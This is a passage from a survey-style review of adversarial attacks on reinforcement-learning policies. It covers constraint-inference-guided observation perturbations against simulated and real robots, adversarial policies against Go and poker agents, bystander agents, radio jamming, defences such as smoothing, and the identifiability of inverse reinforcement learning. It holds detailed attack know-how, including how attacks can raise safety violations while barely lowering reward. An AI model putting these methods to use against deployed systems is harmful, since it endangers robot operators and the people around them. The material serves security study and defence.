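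The second model, $f$, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and is trained only on the recordings. The third is the surrogate policy $\hat\pi$, which is the learner at the end of the last round. The procedure does not train the surrogate to reproduce the recorded actions, so it is closer to another policy for the same task, with an inferred version of the same limits, than to a copy of the victim.

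At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$ in any coordinate, that maximises

$$\hat c\big(f(o_t,\; \hat\pi(o_t + \delta))\big)$$

The surrogate receives the perturbed observation, but $f$ receives the true one, because the perturbation changes only what the policy sees. The gradient is a product of three factors:

$$J_{\hat\pi}^{\top}\; J_f^{\top}\; \nabla \hat c$$

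$J_{\hat\pi}$ measures how the surrogate's action changes with its input, $J_f$ how the predicted next observation changes with the action, and $\nabla \hat c$ how the score changes with that observation. Suppose the only input is the car's speed, and the surrogate adds 2 units of throttle for each unit the speed reading drops. If each unit of throttle adds 0.5 to the next speed and each unit of speed adds 3 to the score, the product is $-2 \times 0.5 \times 3 = -3$. The attacker therefore lowers the speed reading, and the car accelerates.

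The attacker repeats this calculation 25 times, moving each coordinate by $0.05\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and passes the result to the victim.

### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues tested three perturbation sizes on each of five tasks. The table gives the average cost per episode, counting 1 for each step in violation. Episodes last at most 300 steps, or 1,001 in the driving simulator MetaDrive.

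| Task | Violation | No attack | Smallest $\varepsilon$ | Largest $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| CarRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | Exceeding 10 km/h | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

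The attack did more damage than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also did more damage than attacks that use the victim's own critics. The harm on MetaDrive was small in absolute terms, at about 12 steps of speeding per episode.

It did less damage than random noise on CarRun at the smallest perturbation size and on DroneRun at the two smaller sizes. Another of their experiments helps to explain the DroneRun failure. They computed perturbations with the victim's own gradients, using either the inferred constraint or constraints trained on shuffled labels, which carry no information about the recordings. The table compares the average costs at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ with those of random noise and the full attack:

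| Task | Random noise | Shuffled constraint, victim's gradients | Inferred constraint, victim's gradients | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 | 96.8 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 58.5 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 | 65.6 |

The inferred constraint was useful on every task, including DroneRun. The surrogate failed on DroneRun, where its gradients evidently didn't match the victim's. On CarCircle, the surrogate's gradients worked almost as well as the victim's own.

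A simpler attacker could skip inferring the constraint and push the victim towards any state unlike those in the recordings. Fan and colleagues tried three ways of measuring how much a state differs from the recorded ones, and attacks using the inferred constraint did more damage than the best of these in 9 of 12 conditions. On DroneCircle at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, for example, the average cost was 43.2 with the inferred constraint and 17.8 with the best alternative. The learner's practice probably accounts for the difference, because it shows which states a policy reaches when it pursues reward without restraint.

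### When the reward hides the harm

An operator who monitors only the reward could miss such an attack. On MetaDrive, the average return was 256.5 without an attack and between 246.7 and 255.8 under attack, a drop of at most 4%.

On DroneRun, as the perturbations grew, the return under attack rose from 829 to 964 and the cost, which measures safety violations, rose from 9 to 256. The same policy earned 1,137 without an attack, so an operator who knew the normal return would have noticed a drop, but could not have told from the return that the violations were getting worse.

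Total cost can also be misleading. On DroneCircle, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 94% at $\varepsilon = 0.20$. Shorter episodes leave less time for violations, so total cost fell at the larger values of $\varepsilon$ even though cost per step nearly tripled.

### Recordings of a different policy

In the experiments so far, the recordings came from the victim. Fan and colleagues also trained the attacker's three models on recordings of a "donor", a policy trained independently for the same task, and used them to attack a victim the attacker had never recorded. They tested 11 donor-victim pairs at three perturbation sizes each.

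The cost with the donor's recordings was a median of 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own. The donor's recordings beat random noise in 25 of the 33 conditions, and the victim's own in only 19. On CarRun, constraint inference failed with the victims' own recordings, possibly because violations are rare there. Swapping the recordings of two policies made the attack work on both, raising the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. For one DroneRun pair, the attack failed in one direction.

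Watching this victim therefore added almost nothing to what the attacker could learn from another safe policy. This makes sense because the attacker uses the recordings to learn the dynamics, which belong to the environment, and to get examples of acceptable states, which are much the same for every policy under the same limit. An operator who keeps a robot's logs secret gains little protection if someone else publishes logs of a similar robot doing the same job.

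This attacker still uses the recordings to learn where the limit lies, which can't be learned from the reward alone. But an attacker who already knows the limit, such as a posted speed limit, could train a safe policy in the replica and record that instead. Fan and colleagues didn't test this, but those recordings should work about as well as any others. Recordings made by someone else are most useful when the limit is private or hard to guess.

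The donors shared the victim's task and dynamics, and recordings from a machine with different dynamics may be less useful. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), constraint inference finds approximately the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. A car heading for a wall at full speed is in such a state well before it hits the wall. How long before depends on its brakes, so a constraint inferred from a car with weak brakes would be wrong for one with strong brakes.

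Anwar and colleagues transferred a constraint from a simulated four-legged "ant" robot to a simple point robot. The constraint was a forbidden region of the floor. For this test, they inferred it from position alone, which means the same thing for both robots.

### A trial on a real robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. An encoder compresses the robot's camera image into 128 numbers, and the policy receives these and the measured forward speed and turning rate. Each run was a segment of up to 300 steps.

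With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 segments, typically after about 93 steps. The robot never left the track in 20 segments without an attack, 5 with random noise of the same size, or 9 with random noise of twice that size. Fan and colleagues ran the conditions in blocks over two days instead of alternating them, but changes in the track or the robot are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

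The trial also shows that the inferred constraint helps when the attacker's gradients are poor. Two attacks that used the same surrogate, but only tried to change its action as much as possible, drove the robot off the track in 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 segments. With the victim's own gradients, an action-changing attack and the constraint-based attack each succeeded in 5 of 5. An attacker with good gradients can apparently do without the constraint on this track, since almost any large steering error ends the run.

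An attack based on the victim's critic succeeded in only 3 of 10 segments. The critic's estimates barely changed across the permitted perturbations, and following them mainly reduced the throttle. Beating an attack that uses the victim's critics is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

The attack requires a compromised perception pipeline, because the attacker changes the 130 numbers after the encoder has produced them. Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera. The attacker's models also take encoded observations as input, so training them from video of the robot would require access to the encoder or its output.

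### Steering the victim towards a chosen behaviour

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes the behaviour imitation attack (BIA), in which an attacker might make a robot arm close a window it was trained to open. The attack's demonstrations come from a policy trained to close windows, so they contain no information about the victim.

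BIA trains an adversary, a second policy whose action is the false observation it shows the victim. The victim acts on that observation, and the environment moves to its next state. The victim is treated as part of the adversary's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning works without the victim's gradients. A discriminator like the one in GAIL provides the reward by comparing the victim's behaviour with the demonstrations.

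Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using 20 demonstrations for each. The version that has access to the victim's actions made the victim close the window in 72% of episodes and close a drawer in all of them. It made the victim open the window in only 12% of episodes and never made it open the drawer. They attribute these failures to the large difference between what the victim normally does and what the attacker wants. In the four tasks where they varied the number of demonstrations, using four demonstrations worked nearly as well as using 20.

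The "no-box" version of BIA doesn't see the victim's actions, but it isn't passive, because the victim acts on false observations throughout the adversary's training and the adversary learns from the states that follow. As with SEBA, an observer would have to train BIA against a copy of the victim. Fan and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, needs the victim only when the attack begins. BIA was also weak on image inputs. In a small maze, it raised the victim's average reward from 0.37 to only 0.48, while an attack with full access reached 0.92.

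### Hardening the policy or spoiling the recordings

Fan and colleagues tried their attack on policies that Liu and colleagues had hardened in two ways. Adversarial training exposes the policy to perturbed observations while it learns. Smoothing adds a penalty whenever a perturbation changes the policy's action probabilities. Each method has variants that differ in how training chooses the perturbations. The table gives the average cost under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.10$:

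| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, reward-raising | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, cost-raising | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothing, action-changing | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing, cost-raising | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, reward-raising | 31.3 | 13.8 | not tested |

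Smoothing against cost-raising perturbations nearly eliminated the violations on CarCircle, where even an attack using the victim's own gradients reached only 7.5. On DroneRun, however, smoothing reduced the return without an attack from 1,137 to 553. The missing entry is for a policy that had almost no return even without an attack. Adversarial training helped somewhat on CarCircle but made the policy more vulnerable on DroneRun.

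Liu and colleagues had found the opposite. In their CarCircle tests, cost-raising attacks on adversarially trained policies produced average costs of about 1 to 2, compared with 91 for the type of smoothing that did best against Fan and colleagues' attack. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues tested with perturbations of the same size as in training, whereas those in the table are two to four times as large. They also averaged over five training runs, while Fan and colleagues tested one policy per setting, so the 0.8 could reflect one unusually robust policy.

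Yamabe and colleagues also found smoothing more reliable than adversarial training, which tends to protect a policy only against the attacks used in training. Their variant, which smooths the policy most strongly early in an episode, retained on average 28% more of the original task's reward than uniform smoothing, with similar robustness on most tasks.

A policy can also keep a margin below the limit. Fan and colleagues tested CarRun policies that had been trained with a different algorithm, FOCOPS, to drive more slowly. These policies earned 7% to 15% less reward than the ordinary policy but had no violations at $\varepsilon \le 0.10$. At $\varepsilon = 0.20$ their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy.

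Finally, the owner can contaminate recordings before releasing them. Fan and colleagues added noise to the observations or actions, or replaced a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. On CarCircle, the attack then did between 0.71 and 1.25 times as much damage as with clean recordings. On DroneRun at the two smaller perturbation sizes, it did 2.4 to 25 times as much. Contamination weakened the attack fairly consistently only on DroneCircle, where it also made the recordings much less useful to legitimate users. The return of a policy trained to imitate them fell from 740 to 387 or less. The donor result suggests that an attacker can also avoid contaminated recordings by using clean ones of another safe policy.

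## Exploiting recorded play as an opponent in the same environment

An attacker who can't perturb a victim's observations may still be able to play against it, drive beside it or transmit on the same radio band. The victim's observations are then genuine, but they depend partly on the attacker's behaviour. A recording of the victim can help the attacker choose that behaviour.

### Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable player

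Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the loser of each round pays the winner 1. Always playing paper beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter, so it earns an average of 0.25 per round. Playing each move with equal probability earns 0 on average, whatever the victim does. This is the game's Nash equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly.

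The attacker has to estimate the victim's habits from a finite record. After 20 rounds, the standard error of the estimated share of rock is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 20}$, or about 0.11. Paper is the best response to the observed frequencies only if rock makes up more than a third of the record and scissors less than a third, which is true of about 77% of 20-round records. For most of the other records, the best response is rock, which breaks even against this victim. For about 4% of records, it is scissors, which loses 0.25 per round. On average, the attacker earns 0.18 per round instead of 0.25.

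A longer recording reduces this error but does not protect the attacker if the victim changes. If the owner replaces the policy with one that always plays scissors, constant paper loses every round. A strategy's exploitability, the most it can lose per round relative to the value of the game, is 1 for constant paper and 0 for the equilibrium strategy. A best response is computed as if the attacker's model of the victim were correct, however weak the evidence for it.

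### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, propose a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The attacker assumes that the opponent follows the model $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible against the attacker. The response is the strategy $\sigma$ that maximises

$$p\,u(\sigma, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')$$

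where $u$ is the attacker's expected winnings. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) presents the same problem as an ordinary game that starts with a hidden coin toss. One outcome forces the opponent to follow the model, the other leaves the opponent free, and only the opponent sees the result. An attacker can therefore use any program that computes equilibria.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, with the correct model and $p = 0.75$, the restricted Nash response is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. It earns 0.167 per round and can lose at most 0.333. Playing paper in a random third of the rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest has the same maximum loss but earns only 0.083. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response does.

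They tested the method on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about $10^{18}$ states, so they grouped similar hands and computed strategies in a version with 6.45 billion states. For each of seven poker programs, they counted how often it folded, called or raised in each situation, then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to the resulting model. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The last two columns average over all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy.

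| Recorded program | Near-equilibrium strategy against it | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
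| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The best responses won large amounts from the programs they were built for but often lost to others. For example, the response to A60 lost 701 per hand to A80. The restricted responses, with $p$ chosen to keep exploitability near 100, gave up most of the winnings against the two weakest programs. In return, their averages were close to the 56 that the near-equilibrium strategy averaged without using any recorded play.

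Recordings of a program closely related to the victim can be nearly as useful as recordings of the victim itself, depending on the type of response the attacker builds from them. S1239 and S1399 came from the same equilibrium-finding method and differ only in how long it ran. Against S1239, a restricted response built from recordings of S1399 won 105 per hand, compared with 111 for one built from recordings of S1239. The near-equilibrium strategy won 70 with no recordings, so the S1399 recordings provided about 85% of the gain that recordings of S1239 did. They were much less useful for full best responses, which won 75 with recordings of S1399 and 106 with recordings of S1239.

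An attacker can also prepare several responses and choose among them during play. Johanson and colleagues gave a selection algorithm four restricted responses and had it play 1,000-hand matches against two programs absent from the recordings. The algorithm won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, but it did poorly when it chose among best responses instead.

### Records from ordinary play

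The poker models needed recordings that an observer would rarely get. Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands per program, played against a trivial opponent that called and raised at random. This opponent put the programs in a wide range of situations. Recordings of a program playing against itself or a near-equilibrium opponent had to be considerably longer to be useful. An observer can't choose whom the victim plays, so collecting data this way is closer to querying the victim than to watching it.

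*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested restricted Nash responses built from poorer records. The victim was a slightly too aggressive poker program that a perfect opponent, using the same simplified version of the game, could beat by 0.028 bets per hand. With fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, raising $p$ made the responses win less from the victim and become more exploitable. Even a million hands of the victim playing against itself were of no use. In situations missing from the record, the model of the victim always called by default, and the responses exploited this behavior, which the real victim did not have.

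Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets a separate level of trust for each situation $I$. The attacker assumes that the opponent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(I)\,\sigma_{\text{fix}}(I,a) + \big(1 - P(I)\big)\,\sigma'(I,a)$$

where $\sigma'$ is the strategy of an opponent who is free to play as well as possible. In one version, $P(I)$ rises in proportion to the number of times the situation appears in the recording, until it reaches a maximum after ten. If the maximum is 1 and the victim faced a situation four times, the attacker gives the model a weight of 0.4. In situations that never appear, the attacker prepares for the worst.

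Data-biased responses were useful with every amount of data tried. With 100 or 1,000 hands they gained very little over equilibrium play, but they also added little risk as long as the maximum trust was below 1. They also worked with recordings of self-play, though less well than with recordings against the random opponent. The self-play result is the best evidence in the poker research that records of ordinary play can help an opponent. However, each recorded hand showed both players' cards, including folded cards that spectators don't normally see, so the records resemble an operator's private logs more than what is visible at the table.

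### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that the method depends on "gifts". An opponent makes a gift by playing a strategy that isn't a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies, so that equilibrium strategy earns more than the value of the game.

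The attacker keeps a running total of these expected gains and risks no more than that total. Suppose an opponent gives away 0.1 chips per hand, and the best response to the attacker's model could lose 0.5 chips in one hand against a perfect opponent. After five hands of equilibrium play, the attacker has accumulated enough to risk the best response once. The attacker then adjusts the total by that hand's expected result, so luck with the cards doesn't affect it.

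Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts because every choice earns exactly 0 against the equilibrium strategy, so an attacker can't profit without taking some risk, even with a perfect recording. In poker, gifts accumulate only once the attacker starts to play, so an earlier recording provides none, though it can help the attacker decide how to use them.

The original algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute in large poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the player's existing strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard, requiring only that exploiting the opponent doesn't make the player more exploitable.

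The agent in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) models its opponent using only habits that differ from equilibrium play by a statistically clear margin, then computes restricted responses to that model. Before using a response, the agent calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds 0.15 chips per hand. This limits the expected loss even when the model is wrong, but it requires a game small enough to solve.

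The agent played Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, in matches of 800 hands. In the last fifth of a match, it earned an average of 0.21 chips per hand against 24 flawed opponents, compared with 1.17 for a best response computed with perfect knowledge. A less cautious agent used the same kind of model but played the full best response half of the time. It earned about as much, but a perfect opponent could have taken up to 2.04 chips per hand from it.

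The agent had difficulty confirming small errors spread over many decisions. Li and Huang estimate that it needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, partly because it requires a wide margin and tests 30 frequencies at once. An 800-hand match gives only tens of observations per type of situation. Of 12 opponents with such errors, the agent began exploiting 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000.

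Large errors can also go unnoticed if they occur in rare situations. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfectly informed player, but the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands. The agent learned while playing, so these experiments don't test preparation from a fixed log. An observer with 800 hands of somebody else's games would have just as little evidence and no control over which situations came up.

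### Adversarial policies

In robot control and video games, an attacker usually can't calculate a best response, but can train one by reinforcement learning. As in BIA, the fixed victim, with policy $\pi^v$, counts as part of the attacker's environment, so the next state follows the attacker's action $a$ with probability

$$q(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a^v} \pi^v(a^v \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a, a^v)$$

where $a^v$ is the victim's action. The attacker doesn't need to know this formula's terms, because playing against the victim produces samples from it.

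*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) used this method against simulated humanoid and ant-like robots in two-player contests. Each adversary was trained with PPO for 20 million time steps against a fixed victim, without access to the victim's parameters. Many adversaries won without playing the game well. In You Shall Not Pass, where the victim has to run past a blocker, the adversary collapsed into strange postures on the ground and the victim fell over. The attack worked through the victim's observations of the adversary, and victims that couldn't see the adversary's position resisted it far better.

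*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual assumption in this line of work as black-box access to the victim and the ability to easily train against it for many steps. This is far more access than an observer has, because the adversary chooses its own behaviour millions of times and sees how the victim responds, which amounts to querying the victim through the environment.

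The attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, used even more access. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary in games against a fixed version of KataGo. While searching for a move, the adversary also queried KataGo's neural network directly to predict its replies, though it did not use the network's gradients. This access is easy to get because KataGo is open source.

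The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its best-known strategy leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which the adversary then surrounds. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the group. A strong human player on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat KataGo without computer help.

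Finding this weakness took extensive interaction with KataGo, but someone who had only studied records of the successful attacks could then repeat them. Records of KataGo's ordinary games would probably have been much less informative, since normal opponents have little reason to steer towards the positions that expose it. The adversary also won a few percent of its games against two other strong Go programs without further training, so the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo.

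### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, added a copy of the victim to this kind of training. The copy, which they call the imitator, learns by a version of GAIL. At each step it predicts the victim's next action, $\tilde a^v$, and the adversary chooses its own action from $\pi^\alpha(a \mid s, \tilde a^v)$. Training maximises

$$V^\alpha - V^v$$

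the adversary's expected return minus the victim's. Including the second term matters in games where one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss.

In a second version, the imitator also learns to reduce the adversary's return. This makes it a less faithful copy of the victim but a stronger opponent for the adversary to train against.

Bui and colleagues tested both versions in four simulated contests, with 1,000 rounds for each result. The table gives the adversary's win rate. The third column of results shows an earlier method with the same kind of objective but no imitator.

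| Game | Ordinary opponent | Method of Gleave and colleagues | No imitator | Imitator | Stronger imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator helped greatly in Sumo Humans and somewhat in Kick and Defend, but not in the other two games. In Sumo Ants, the adversaries mostly learned to force draws. When draws were counted as successes, the versions with and without an imitator all scored about 80%.

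The imitator makes its predictions from a state the adversary also sees, so in principle they add no information. They probably help by making the victim's behaviour easier to learn. Bui and colleagues also hid the victim from the adversary but still gave it the imitator's predictions. In Sumo Humans, this adversary won 69% of rounds, compared with 1% for the method without an imitator. The comparison favours the imitator because its predictions presumably still carried information about the hidden victim.

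This attack is not passive either. The imitator's training data come from the adversary's own games against the victim, and change as the adversary improves. An observer would have to train the imitator on the victim's games against other opponents, then train the adversary against that copy in a replica environment. Bui and colleagues didn't test this, but one of their theorems indicates the problem. If the imitator learns while the victim faces one opponent, $\pi^\alpha$, and the attacker then uses another, $\pi^{\alpha*}$, the imitator falls short of the best achievable value of its training objective by at most

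$$2K \max_s \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^\alpha(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{\alpha*}(\cdot \mid s)\big)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how differently the two opponents act. $K$ is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 9,900 for a discount factor of 0.99, so the guarantee is informative only if the two opponents behave almost identically. But adversarial policies tend to succeed by behaving unlike normal opponents. An adversary trained against a copy could easily learn to exploit mistakes that only the copy makes, just as the poker responses exploited a habit of calling that the victim didn't have.

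A good copy of the victim could still reduce how much an attacker needs to play against the victim itself. Casper and colleagues trained adversaries in a simulated football game and let some of them see the victim's internal signals at each step. Adversaries that saw the last layer of the victim's network did as well after 5 million steps as adversaries that saw no internal signals did after 50 million. A perfect copy of the network would provide the same signals, but a copy trained from recordings would have different ones, and whether those would also speed up training is unknown.

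### Bystanders and jammers

The attacker can be a bystander instead of the victim's opponent. A bystander takes no part in the victim's task but affects it through the shared environment, as another car on the same road would. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such agents in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, these bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96%. In two driving simulations, they reduced success by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection.

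Peng and colleagues designed the attack for cases where the victim's reward is private. They reward the bystander for visible signs of the victim's failure, such as damage and delay in its task, and train a recurrent network to estimate this reward from what the bystander can see. An observer could learn to recognise such failures from recordings, but the complete attack isn't passive because the bystander learned to cause them by acting around the fixed victim, in one case for about 2 million episodes.

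Radio jamming is a clearer case of listening first and interfering later. In *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018) studied a transmitter that sends only when its trained classifier predicts that the channel is free. A jammer listens to the channel and to the receiver's acknowledgements, the short messages that confirm a successful transmission. It uses these observations to train its own classifier to predict when the next transmission will succeed, and jams at those times.

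This reduced the transmitter's performance much more than jamming at random or whenever the jammer sensed activity. The jammer didn't have to see the transmitter's inputs or copy its decisions exactly, because the acknowledgements revealed successful transmissions, which it was meant to prevent. The jammer prepared passively, but the transmitter's rule came from supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. A transmitter that kept learning could move to other channels or times once the jamming began, and the jammer would then have to listen again.

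## Inferring rewards, training environments and training data

An observer may want to learn private facts about a policy without planning to interfere with it. For example, an observer might use recordings of a hospital's delivery robot to infer how heavily its designers penalised disturbing patients, what kind of building it trained in, or whose data they trained it on.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

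Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Unlike constraint inference, it doesn't assume the reward is known.

A standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes, as in the example of the two bridges, that better trajectories are more likely. If actions have predictable results, a trajectory $\tau$ has the probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\beta \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

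Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the trajectory $\tau$, such as minutes of travel, and $w_i$ is the reward per unit of that feature. As before, $\beta$ measures the agent's consistency and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The algorithm guesses the weights, computes how much of each feature the agent's trajectories would then contain on average, and changes each weight in proportion to

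$$\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{recorded}} - \mathbb{E}_w[\phi_i]$$

It repeats this until the predicted averages match the recorded ones.

Suppose the hospital robot can take a three-minute route past a ward or a five-minute route around it, and the observer knows that the robot loses 1 point per minute. The unknown weight $w$ is the reward for passing the ward. With $w = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that the robot passes the ward on 88% of its trips. If it passes the ward on only 12% of the recorded trips, the algorithm lowers $w$ until the prediction is also 12%, at $w = -4$. Passing the ward therefore lowers the robot's reward by as much as four minutes of travel.

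This estimate depends on $\beta$, which an observer normally doesn't know. If $\beta$ were 2, the same recordings would imply $w = -3$. If the robot were deterministic and always went around the ward, an observer could infer only that $w$ is below $-2$.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

The ward example works because the observer knows everything about the reward except one weight. Without such knowledge, many rewards fit the same behaviour equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same. The best-known is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state, with zero for states that end the episode, and replaces the reward $r$ with

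$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a robot in a hall can go through the left door to a workshop or the right door to an office. It does one job in the room it enters, and then the episode ends. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 10 for the workshop and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left door, to the workshop | 0 | 9 |
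| Job in the workshop | 10 | 0 |
| Right door, to the office | 0 | 0 |
| Job in the office | 5 | 5 |
| Return via the workshop | 9 | 9 |
| Return via the office | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The robot prefers the workshop by the same amount in both cases, so an observer can't tell whether it gets its reward for doing the job or for walking through the door. Adding shaping terms like these to the training reward doesn't change how an optimal policy behaves.

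Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how much remains unknown even if the observer has a perfect record of a stochastic policy, knows the environment and knows $\beta$. They consider an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness. For any choice of a number $v(s)$ for each state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

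produces exactly the observed policy $\pi$. A grid with 100 squares and four moves has 400 rewards to infer. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square add up to 1, so 100 numbers remain free.

A deterministic policy reveals even less about the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any recording. Skalse and colleagues also show that an optimal agent's trajectories constrain the reward very little in states the agent never visits.

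### Predicting behaviour when the environment changes

The ambiguity matters little if the observer only wants to predict the agent's behaviour in the same environment, because the rewards that fit its policy lead to the same choices there. But a copy made by behaviour cloning can predict those choices without an estimate of the reward.

Knowing the reward would be more useful for predicting how the agent will behave after retraining in a changed environment, where the ambiguity matters. Suppose the left door now leads to an empty storeroom where the robot can earn nothing. A robot retrained on the original reward would go to the office. An observer who had inferred the shaped reward, and thought the 9 points were for using the left door, would wrongly predict that it would keep going left.

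The observer could instead assume that the 9 points were for entering the workshop, but would then have no evidence about the reward for entering the storeroom. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Wherever an action's possible results have changed, a reward function can fit the old behaviour and still give that action any expected reward.

If the owner doesn't retrain the robot, it may well keep using the left door because its network hasn't changed. A copy of the policy would then predict its behaviour better than the true reward would.

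### Recordings from several environments

Recordings of two agents with the same reward can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that such recordings determine the reward up to an added constant if the agents' environments differ sufficiently, and that a difference in discount factors alone can be enough. The two policies must imply the same reward for every state and action, which in the grid example gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, the 100 state values for each agent.

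Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test an observer can run. With $|S|$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank $2|S| - 1$. In a 100-square grid, where that rank is 199, they recovered the reward from two agents whose moves were random 40% and 20% of the time, respectively. They also recovered it from two agents that differed only in their discount factors.

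No number of agents is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a company deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The equations for the reward had rank 552 instead of the required 799. But the reward became fully identifiable once the observer knew that it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. Someone who knows a task well enough to guess which terms its reward contains may therefore be able to learn their weights by watching the agents.

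An observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. In a grid with wind, recordings from four wind patterns were enough to determine the best policy for a new pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

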